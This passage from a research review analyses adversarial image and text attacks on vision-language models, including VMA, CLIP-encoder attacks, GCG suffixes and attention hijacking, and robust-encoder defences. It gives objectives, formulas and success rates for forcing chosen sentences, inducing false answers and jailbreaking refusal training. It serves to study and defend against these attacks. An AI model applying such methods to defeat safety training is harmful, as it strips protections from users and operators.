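Wang and colleagues tested hallucination with pictures from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They asked about an object that was there and used their attack, VMA, to make the model answer no. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Unaltered image | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
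| LLaVA | 0.34 | 100.00 | 97.26 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.69 | 100.00 | 99.83 |
| Phi3 | 6.69 | 99.83 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.86 | 98.97 | 99.49 |

Wang and colleagues report a sample of 518 pictures, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures only if the sample was 583. With either sample size, the perturbation caused nearly all of the denials.

The result fits both explanations. Suppose a picture shows a dog and the model answers "No" when asked whether there is one. The perturbation may have made "No" the most likely first token even though the visual tokens still represent a dog, or it may have changed those tokens so that they no longer do. VMA's search accepts either kind of change.

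Follow-up questions could help separate the two. If the user asks whether the dog is missing, a model that no longer detects it should answer "Yes", while a model that the image pushes towards "No" should answer "No" again. A forced "No" would probably also extend to questions about other visible objects. If the model answers everything except the original question correctly, the image has probably changed only its response to that wording, not its perception. A more direct test would compare the encoder's vector for the picture with CLIP's vector for the caption "a photo of a dog", without using the decoder. A sharp drop in similarity would show that the change occurs in the encoder. Wang and colleagues report none of these tests.

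They did try rewording questions unrelated to the picture. With an adversarial image at 16/255, LLaVA named Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web, and gave the same answer when asked who is known as its father. It also named One World Trade Center as the skyscraper that opened on Fifth Avenue in 1931. Misperceiving a picture would not normally change such answers, so an image can apparently cause false statements without changing what the model perceives. Another example, in which LLaVA named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, is weaker because the model dates from 2023 and might have given this answer without an attack.

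### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attacker can also ignore the language model and search for pixels that change the encoder's output. If φ(x) is the vector that the encoder computes for image x, an untargeted attack moves the picture's vector as far as possible from the original:

x′ = arg max D(φ(x′), φ(x)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack instead minimises D(φ(x′), v), where v is the vector of another picture or of a caption. D measures how far apart two vectors are. One common choice is 1 − cos(a, b), where the cosine similarity cos(a, b) is the dot product of a and b divided by the product of their lengths.

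Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let the caption "a tank" have the vector (1, 0) and "an ambulance" the vector (0, 1). A photograph of a tank has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5. Its similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 to "a tank" and 3/5 = 0.6 to "an ambulance". If a perturbation moves the vector to (3, 4), the similarities become 0.6 to "a tank" and 0.8 to "an ambulance", and CLIP now matches the photograph to the ambulance.

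This search needs no prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the user will ask. It also doesn't use the decoder's weights. When the model then describes an ambulance, it most likely does so because its visual tokens represent one. But the attacker can choose only the scene, not the exact words.

The first attacks of both kinds on vision-language models date from 2023. Schlarmann and Hein made models such as OpenFlamingo produce chosen sentences or wrong captions by computing gradients through the whole model. Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced AttackVLM, which used public encoders such as CLIP to match a picture's vector to that of a caption or a second picture. They then tested the resulting picture on other models. *VEAttack* (2025) used only the vision encoder and the image.

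In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested encoder-only attacks on four newer models. They randomly paired 1,000 photographs with other photographs as targets. A small language model then compared one-sentence descriptions to judge whether the attack had worked. The budgets of 0.05 and 0.20 were about 13/255 and 51/255, so even the smaller budget exceeded those in most of the VMA tests.

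| Model | Description changed, 0.05 | Target described, 0.05 | Target described, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Making a description wrong is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, because almost any large change to the vector is enough. The figures for changed descriptions may be somewhat too high, since two correct descriptions of the same picture can emphasise different things, and Zini and colleagues give no random-noise baseline.

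They call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but a weak search is a more likely explanation for the low attack success rates. The search ran for only 50 steps and did slightly worse with a larger budget. VMA also controlled the related model Phi3 almost perfectly with a much smaller budget, although it used the whole model.

Attacking the encoder takes little compute because it holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in these models. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues made an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

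Other recent attacks try to make the target less specific to one encoder. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generates several pictures of the target, such as an ambulance, and moves the adversarial image towards a weighted mixture of them, because a single picture shows only one way the target could look. It also matches the vectors at intermediate layers of the encoder. The aim is to fool models that the attacker cannot access, including commercial ones.

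The projector offers another point of attack. In models such as BLIP-2, it is a network called a Q-Former, which uses 32 learned queries to extract different aspects of the picture. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, compare the output of every query with the vector of the target text and increase the highest similarity:

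s = max cos(qᵢ, t), taken over the 32 query outputs qᵢ

Here t is the vector of the target text. Two further terms in their objective optimise the image to make the Q-Former generate that text and classify it as matching the image. To change a single detail, they also keep outputs unrelated to the target close to their original values. In their example, the model gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat but still describes the road conditions correctly. A general loss of visual information could not produce such a selective error.

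### How ordinary hallucination differs

Models also misdescribe unaltered images. One cause is the associations they learn from text and captions. If "knife" and "fork" often appear together in the training data, a model may report a knife when it detects only a fork. Another cause is that the decoder underuses the visual tokens, which some researchers explain in terms of attention. The encoder may also fail to represent the relevant detail.

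POPE gives some evidence that models report objects out of habit. Its questions include absent objects chosen at random, absent objects that are common in general, and absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group is called "adversarial", although the images are not perturbed. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 score of 85.9 with the random group and 82.6 with the adversarial group. F1 combines how often the model's "yes" is right with how many of the objects present it finds. The small gap suggests that expectation plays a part but does not explain most of the errors.

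Perception errors remain common in the newest models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. In another 8%, the tested model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, which looks more like a habitual response than a perception error. A second language model assigned the same cause as the first in 84% of cases.

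The 73% figure does not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that the encoder caused the errors, since an answer can be wrong because the encoder lost a detail or because the decoder misread the tokens. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual questions that people can solve, likewise notes of its own results that accuracy alone does not isolate the cause of an error.

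More reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model was correct on all 16 attempts at four closely related questions. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut this rate by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. One would expect this if the visual information was already missing or distorted before the reasoning began.

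Ordinary errors tend to stay close to the truth. In 40% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An attacker can induce errors unrelated to the picture, such as making a model describe a tank as an ambulance. Both kinds of error can be failures of perception, but ordinary errors reflect what is hard to see in the picture, whereas an attacker chooses which way the model errs.

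### Training an encoder on adversarial images

If the encoder is a shared weak component, a more robust one should prevent several kinds of failure. Developers usually make encoders more robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the network and adjust its weights so that it still gives the right output.

Mao and colleagues developed an early version for CLIP called TeCoA. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every photograph x with label y, an inner search finds the perturbed image z that does the most damage, and training then reduces the loss

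L = −log [exp(cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σ exp(cos(φ(z), t_k))], summed over all labels k

where t_k is the vector of a caption naming label k. The loss is low when the perturbed photograph is still closest to its own label.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the training protects only distinctions between ImageNet's labels and can distort everything else. They also point out that cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction. In the tank example, (4, 3) and (8, 6) have the same similarity to every caption, but LLaVA's projector receives the vector itself, including its length, and would treat them differently.

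Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps the vector of the perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives for the unaltered image:

L = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², taken over all z within the budget

Moving from (4, 3) to (3, 4) gives a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, and moving from (4, 3) to (8, 6) gives a loss of 16 + 9 = 25, so the loss penalises changes in length as well as direction. The vectors of unaltered pictures should stay almost the same, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the projector or decoder. The fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

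### What changed when only the encoder was replaced

Schlarmann and colleagues put both kinds of encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and kept the rest of the model unchanged, which is close to the ideal test of whether the failures share a weak component. The robust encoders in the table were trained with a budget of 4/255. Caption quality is given as a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

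| Measure | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption quality, unaltered images | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Caption quality, attack at 4/255 | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| Chosen sentence produced, attack at 4/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| POPE score, unaltered images | 84.5 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| Harmful requests answered, unaltered image | 12 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Harmful requests answered, attack at 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
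| Harmful requests answered, attack at 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The attack that tries to make the model output chosen sentences covered more than false descriptions. Its six targets included a web link, a command to send an email, a false claim about vaccines and a rude refusal to answer any more questions. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the robust ones. Replacing the encoder therefore stopped forced text that belongs to several of the six failures, at least with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

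The jailbreak results are similar. A perturbation of 16/255 led the model to answer 12 more harmful requests with the original encoder and 2 more with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, because a stronger attack might do better against the new encoders.

OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but connects it to a different language model in a different way. Pictures perturbed to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions also reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With FARE in place, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same pictures. Since the two models share little else, these pictures probably exploit a weakness in the encoder.

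Replacing the encoder with FARE reduced caption quality on unaltered pictures by 11% and lowered accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, from 37.1% to 27.6%. It stopped the forced false sentences but made ordinary hallucination more common, as the lower POPE scores show. A milder version of FARE, trained at 2/255, scored 80.8 on POPE, and 2% of the forced sentences still got through at 4/255.

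### Newer robust encoders

The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures seems to come mainly from brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of pictures. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on adversarial images from the start, using billions of captioned pictures from the web. LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored 120.1 on captions for unaltered pictures, almost the same as the original model's 121.7. Under attack at 8/255, it scored 76.4, against 30.4 with FARE. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the encoder it replaces, which may account for part of the gain.

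Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, removed this difference by choosing a robust encoder the same size as LLaVA's original one. The encoder had been trained on adversarial images from the web, and they then trained the projector and decoder to work with it. The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests under a strong attack at 8/255.

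| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the projector and decoder | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best version still loses more than half of its caption quality under attack. New ways of fine-tuning CLIP have brought smaller gains than large-scale training. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports improving on FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions at 8/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE because each does better on different image collections. It also shows that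 protection fades quickly when attacks exceed the strength used in training. The version of FARE trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6% of unaltered pictures, 44.6% of pictures attacked at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255.

Malik and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, keeping the original CLIP encoder and training the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images. Caption quality on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strong attack stayed at zero. The decoder evidently could not learn to compensate for an encoder whose output changes so much. This is better evidence that the encoder is at fault than the replacement alone, since a robust encoder might also block attacks on some other component. The experiment tested only LLaVA, so it isn't evidence about models that have no separate encoder.

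### Failures that remain

A robust encoder does not reduce ordinary hallucination. LLaVA's average POPE score was 85.9 with the original encoder and 84.8 with ΔCLIP. Malik and colleagues' robust models beat FARE but all score below the original CLIP, although they write that robust training improves how well descriptions match the picture. If ordinary and induced hallucination had the same cause, removing much of the weakness to perturbations should have reduced both.

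With a larger perturbation of 16/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues could still make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence in 65.0% of attempts with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. The rate was 3.3% for their best model, in which they had also trained the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images. They suspect that TeCoA's rate is lower than FARE's because its output takes little account of the picture.

Stopping a forced sentence does not guarantee a correct description either. In the same tests at 8/255, only 1 of 60 attacks on FARE produced the forced sentence, but the average caption score was 57.9, far below its usual level. Malik and colleagues, however, found that most such attacks on FARE succeeded at 8/255. They ran the search for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used different target captions and a higher image resolution, any of which could explain the difference.

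A robust encoder does not stop jailbreaks that need no perturbation. With FARE, LLaVA still answered 13 of the 40 harmful requests when the picture was unaltered, because its refusal training was as weak as before. Instructions written visibly in a picture should also still work, since a good encoder has to represent text that a person can read. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that perturbations of 16/255 against their most robust models seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. Apparently, once the encoder resists patterns that mean nothing to a person, the search for a perturbation starts to produce the attacker's words instead.

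None of these experiments tested sponge examples or images that make a model copy the user's private text. A robust encoder may well stop both attacks when they depend on small perturbations, but so far the evidence for a shared weakness in the encoder covers only forced sentences, degraded descriptions and jailbreaks.

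## Why small changes to an image have large effects

One possible common cause is the input itself. An attacker can change each of an image's many values by a tiny amount, whereas a text prompt has far fewer tokens, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. If this difference were enough to cause the failures, any model that accepts images would be prone to all of them, whatever its encoder or training.

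### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values, the weights have an average size of m and the budget is ε, an attacker can raise the model's score by

ε × m × n

An attacker changes every pixel value by a small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the score the attacker is targeting. The limit on each change stays the same for larger images, but the number of changes grows.

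As an invented example, suppose that the score is the logarithm of the odds of the target answer, and that moving one value from its minimum to its maximum changes the score by only 0.001 on average. With the 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image and a budget of 8/255, the score can rise by 338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 10.6. This multiplies the odds by about 40,000, which raises the probability of a target from 0.1% to about 98%.

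Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half of the changes raise it and the other half lower it. In this example, the typical net change is 0.001 × 8/255 × √338,688, or about 0.018, which is 582 times smaller than when every change raises the score. This fits the sponge experiments, where random noise had little effect on answer length.

The same paper tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

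Having many pixels does not by itself make a model vulnerable to small changes. If a model takes larger pictures but each pixel matters proportionally less, m × n stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore calls high dimension a "potential cause". Vulnerability also depends on how closely the classifier's boundary between two classes matches the true one, because a picture is adversarial only if the classifier's label changes while the correct label does not. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which some linear classifiers were not vulnerable to adversarial examples.

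### Where the linear picture fails

Deep networks are not linear, but the argument would still work if they were nearly linear within the budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested this on small image classifiers, which divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. A straight line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the simple argument were right. In one set of tests, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

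Crossing many regions matters because their slopes differ. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks were more linear than ordinary ones. Because of this, and because a linear model with small weights is hard to attack, linearity cannot itself be the weakness.

Attacks on vision-language models also suggest that linearity is only part of the explanation. If the models were linear within the perturbation budget, a single step along the gradient would be enough, but VMA needed 26 steps on average against Phi3. Many small changes still add up within each step, but the attacker has to recompute the gradient before the next one.

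The length of the output matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) directly changed the internal vectors of language models. The number of output tokens an attacker could control grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker could change. Changing the vectors of a single input token could dictate up to about 100 output tokens, and each bit of output required 16 to 25 bits of control over the input. Fort sees this as support for the idea that attacks work because the input has many more dimensions than the output. An image gives an attacker less control, because the encoder and projector limit which visual tokens it can produce.

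### Images against text

Wang and colleagues compared image and text inputs by adding random noise to images and replacing words in the prompt with synonyms. The noise changed the models' output probabilities more. This is weak evidence because the result depends on how strong the noise is and how many words change, and no amount of noise obviously equals one synonym. Synonyms also preserve the prompt's meaning by design.

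Comparing optimised attacks is more informative. The usual text attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a string of tokens to the prompt, uses the gradient to find token swaps that might help, tests many of them and keeps the best. Bailey and colleagues ran GCG on the same LLaVA model that they attacked with images.

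| Attack | Fixed sentence | Copying the user's text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| GCG | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Image attacks had a large advantage over the text attack GCG when the output had to be exact. For jailbreaks, where many different outputs count as success, the image attack led by only 10 points at 8/255 and did worse than GCG at 4/255.

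The comparison may also have favored the image by giving it more tokens than the text. Bailey and colleagues let GCG choose 32 text tokens, which they describe as the number an image takes up in LLaVA. But the patch sizes they report imply an image 224 pixels wide, which LLaVA's encoder would normally divide into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. On the other hand, the text could be complete nonsense, while the image had to stay close to a photograph.

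### Is text safer, or only harder to search?

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can form about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, but it is hard to use the gradient to choose among them. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is never a very small change. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes gradient-based guesses about which tokens to use as noisy, and adds that attackers who search among continuous vectors instead often cannot convert the result back into tokens that work.

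*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another flaw in GCG, which ranks swaps by a dot product. A swap can therefore score well because it makes a large change, even if the change is mostly in the wrong direction. Suppose the most useful direction is (1, 0). A swap that moves a token's vector by (1, 0) scores 1, while one that moves it by (2, 4) scores 2, even though it moves mostly sideways. Ranking swaps first by direction raised success rates and reduced the number of steps.

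Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that text attacks missed prompts that would have worked. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a very unlikely token, and then tested whether two standard attacks could find any prompt that did the same. The attacks succeeded in 11.1% and 3.1% of cases. When the attacks could choose ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would break models that seemed safe.

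Later work has largely confirmed this. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of 33 existing text attacks and had them write better search algorithms. In one test, the algorithms had to find 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. On new targets, the strongest existing method had a loss of 4.02, or 2.45 after tuning, while the best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. The same algorithm made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions, output a chosen word in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best older method. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, so the older attacks were much weaker than those techniques allowed.

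Much of the gap that Bailey and colleagues measured is therefore probably due to the weakness of GCG. It is unclear how much would remain with a better search, because forcing one word is easier than forcing a whole sentence after a thousand different instructions.

The random-token test also shows that Fort's ratio does not hold for text. A prompt containing the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them can control all ten output tokens, and it is only a few tokens longer than the target.

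### Images made of discrete tokens

Some models allow a more direct test of continuity because they convert images into tokens from a fixed list. Meta's Chameleon turns each image into 1,024 tokens. For each token, it picks the closest entry on the list, a choice that has no useful gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) replaced this step with a small network that approximates it smoothly. They then searched for images that made the model agree to harmful requests, with no limit on how much an image could be changed.

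| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| GCG | 63.8% |
| Image, smooth replacement left in place | 71.3% |
| The same image attack, real conversion restored | 47.5% |

The images beat GCG only on a modified version of the model, with the smooth replacement in place. With a different replacement network, success fell from 70.0% to zero once the real conversion was restored. The image search still needed well under half of GCG's computation. These results support the idea that continuity makes images easier to attack, although a better imitation of the conversion might have recovered some of the lost success.

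Models that convert images into discrete tokens are still vulnerable, because small pixel changes can push a patch from one token to another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that such attacks work on classification, image search and captioning. Adversarial training of the tokenizer alone made the systems considerably more robust.

### The certified-radius argument

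Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that images are the weaker input. It compares certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which the model's answer provably stays the same. The proof adds random noise to the input and considers how often each answer comes up, a technique known as randomised smoothing. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the radii are

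image: (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

text: the larger of log(p_A / p_B) / (2ω) and −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ω

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the image, and ω sets the scale of the noise in the word vectors. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image radius is always smaller.

The formulas do not support this conclusion, because distances between pixels and distances between word vectors have no common unit. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the image radius is 0.84σ and the text radius is 0.92/ω, so which is larger depends on σ and ω. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and ω = 1, the image radius is 0.21 and the text radius is 0.92. Rescaling the same pixel values to run from 0 to 255 raises σ to 63.75 and the image radius to about 54. The image radius is then larger than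 the text radius, although the model and the picture have not changed.

The result also covers much smaller changes than those made by the attacks it is meant to explain. Both radii measure the sum of all changes to the input. With image values on a scale from 0 to 1, the image guarantee in this example covers a total change of 0.21, while moving every value in a LLaVA-1.5 image by 8/255 gives a total of about 10,600. The proof also considers only the first token of the answer.

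Even in a common unit, a smaller certified radius would not mean a more vulnerable input, because a certificate is only a guaranteed minimum and the model may withstand much larger changes than anyone can prove. The number of pixels does appear in another formula that Wang and colleagues quote, which caps the radius when each value has its own limit on how much it can change. With the same probabilities and 338,688 values, the largest radius smoothing can prove is about 0.009σ, or roughly half a brightness step when σ is 0.25.

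The argument also relies on a Lipschitz bound for the text encoder, which limits how much the encoder can enlarge a difference between two inputs. This upper limit does not show that any enlargement occurs, in text or in images.

### What continuity leaves unexplained

Continuous input makes attacks easier to find, but not inevitable. LLaVA receives the same number of continuous pixel values with the robust FARE encoder as with the original CLIP encoder, yet FARE stopped every forced sentence at 4/255. Since n and ε in the linear formula were the same in both cases, the difference must come from how sensitive training made the encoder.

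Models with ordinary encoders also differ in how much a successful attack changes the image. Carlini and colleagues used images to force toxic output from every model they attacked, but the average perturbation had a length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. They attribute such differences to details of how developers build each model.

Continuity also doesn't explain why some failures are harder to cause than others in the same model. For example, the false belief about the Eiffel Tower was harder to cause than a fixed sentence. The number of pixels and the budget were the same, so the difference depends on how the decoder has to use the altered visual tokens.

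## Attention as a possible common cause

The decoder uses attention to combine the image with the prompt, so a defect in attention could affect every kind of answer. The usual hypothesis is that a successful adversarial image draws so much attention to the visual tokens that the user's words no longer affect the answer. This would explain how one image can make a model respond with the same sentence to thousands of unrelated instructions.

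### Images that survive a new question

*Attention Hijacking* examines what happens inside InternVL-2.5, an open model, when the user asks a question that the attacker did not use in the search. Each decoder layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. As PGD improved an image, a few heads in the middle layers gave more weight to the visual tokens and less to the question. With new questions, this pattern persisted when the attack worked and broke down when it failed.

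This is only a correlation, and part of it may be an artefact, because the researchers measured attention while the model wrote its answer. When an attack fails, the model writes a different answer, which responds to the question and therefore has to draw on it.

To go further, the researchers added a term to the attacker's usual loss that rewards attention to the image. For each word of the target answer and each selected head, let a_img be the average weight on a visual token and a_txt the average weight on a token of the question. The new term is

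L = Σ max(0, r − a_img / a_txt)², summed over the selected heads and the target words

where r is the ratio the attacker wants. If r is 2 and the actual ratio is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25, and it falls to zero once the ratio reaches 2. Because these are averages per token, a modest ratio can mean a very uneven total. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens and a 20-token question, a ratio of 2 gives the image about 58 times as much attention as the question.

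The tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and five target sentences, and counted only exact matches as successes. Each cell gives the success rate with the original question, then with unrelated questions.

| Model | PGD | VMA | *Attention Hijacking* |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% → 3.5% | 94.4% → 0.1% | 97.8% → 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% → 23.8% | 98.8% → 8.6% | 98.0% → 67.4% |
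| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% → 1.6% | 85.6% → 0.3% | 88.0% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% → 29.6% | 98.0% → 0.1% | 98.0% → 64.5% |

VMA did at least as well as PGD on the original question but worse on unrelated ones in all four models. Optimizing an image more effectively for one question apparently makes the attack depend more on that question.

In a separate test on InternVL-2.5 with one target sentence, removing the attention term reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. The full method also optimises each image on two rewordings of the question, but these matter much less. Removing them lowered the success rate only to 96.0%, and adding them to PGD raised its rate only from 1.2% to 12.2%.

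The attention term therefore helps an attacker find images that work with many questions. This doesn't prove that the shift in attention makes the images work, because the term also changes the pixels, which affect everything else the decoder computes. Three other formulas for encouraging attention to the image gave success rates of 93.3%, 73.0% and 20.0% on unrelated questions. The least successful one pushed the decoder to ignore the question entirely and spread its attention evenly over the image. That goal may have been too hard to reach, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignoring the text completely works best.

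An attack also doesn't need the image to dominate most of the decoder. Plain PGD usually succeeded on the original question, even though the text kept more weight than the image in most heads. Bailey and colleagues' universal images also worked without an attention term. Optimising over many prompts may have produced the same attention pattern anyway, but they did not measure this.

### Jailbreaks, false answers and long answers

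The same term helped produce other failures. The target output was an agreeing opening for jailbreaks and "No, there is nothing in the image" for hallucination. On the prompt used in the search, all three methods in the table succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, again at 16/255. The table shows the results for other prompts.

| Failure and test prompts | Unaltered image | PGD | VMA | *Attention Hijacking* |
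|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, other harmful requests | 4% | 46.2% | 14.0% | 94.0% |
| Hallucination, other questions about the picture | 22% | 39.6% | 26.8% | 95.6% |

For sponge examples, the term likewise kept answers long on new prompts. With the forced refusal used as a target sentence, this makes four failures that transfer to new prompts more easily when the image dominates attention. But attacks without the term caused the same failures on the original prompt, so the four results share a way to generalise an attack.

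The hallucination result also bears on whether a perturbed image changes what the model perceives. VMA raised the rate of wrong answers to other questions about the same picture by less than five percentage points, so its images did not hide the whole scene or make the model answer "No" to questions in general. The images made with the attention term did affect answers to the other questions, but by forcing the model to output one sentence, so this effect is little evidence of a change in perception.

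In a jailbreak, the model can ignore the text only briefly. The attention term covers only the opening words of the answer, in which the model agrees to the harmful request. To carry out the request, the model must then use the text again.

### Weight and influence

A large attention weight does not always mean a large influence. A layer multiplies each weight by the token's value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 therefore contributes at most 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 can contribute 0.2.

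Vision-language models have many tokens of the first kind, known as attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some visual tokens attract high attention despite being irrelevant to the word the model is processing. Their hidden states have extreme values in the same dimensions as the beginning-of-text token's, which is a well-known sink in language models. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that visual sinks have unusually small value vectors. In one example, removing them freed 5.3% of the attention, and nearly all of it moved to sinks in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the input. Part of a measured shift in attention from text to image could therefore be a shift between tokens that contribute little.

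Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, avoided this problem by including the value vectors in their measure of influence. They studied text-only models and the nonsense strings that the GCG attack adds to a harmful request. These strings contributed over 1.5 times as much to the decoder's state just before the answer as other added text did, and the strings that worked on the most requests contributed most.

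A chat prompt ends with a few marker tokens that open the model's turn. Ben-Tov and colleagues also stopped these markers from attending to the added string in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and the attacks consistently failed. Blocking the string's other routes to the answer had much less effect. Even when the researchers forced the answer to begin by agreeing, the route through the markers still mattered for most strings. In a reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, they copied the markers' attention output from a successful attack into a failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

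This single route from the string to the answer was necessary and, in most cases, sufficient. That is informative because it singles out one route, whereas cutting every route would prove nothing, since information passes between tokens only through attention. For text jailbreaks, the result is much better evidence of a mechanism than any correlation, but it does not show that perturbed images use the same route.

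It also suggests that the hypothesis about images is too narrow, because here one piece of text dominated another. *Attention Hijacking* likewise describes a reversed attack that adds optimised vectors to the question and rewards attention to the text. With unrelated images, it produced the target answer in 98.0% of cases, compared with 91.0% for PGD. In general, the attacker's tokens dominate, whether they come from an image or from text. For universal attacks, this is almost true by definition, since an answer that stays the same when the rest of the input changes must depend mainly on the part the attacker controls.

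### Attention to the request and to safety instructions

A narrower hypothesis, which covers only jailbreaks, is that the model may comply because it stops attending to the harmful words or to the instructions to refuse.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured attention to the harmful request in four text-only models. In Gemma2-9B, the median head gave the request about 80% of its usual attention at the start of a GCG attack and about 30% at the end. Extra text always takes some attention away from the request, but the added string stayed at 60 tokens, so its length cannot explain the drop. The researchers found similar drops for jailbreaks that use natural-language prompts or long series of examples.

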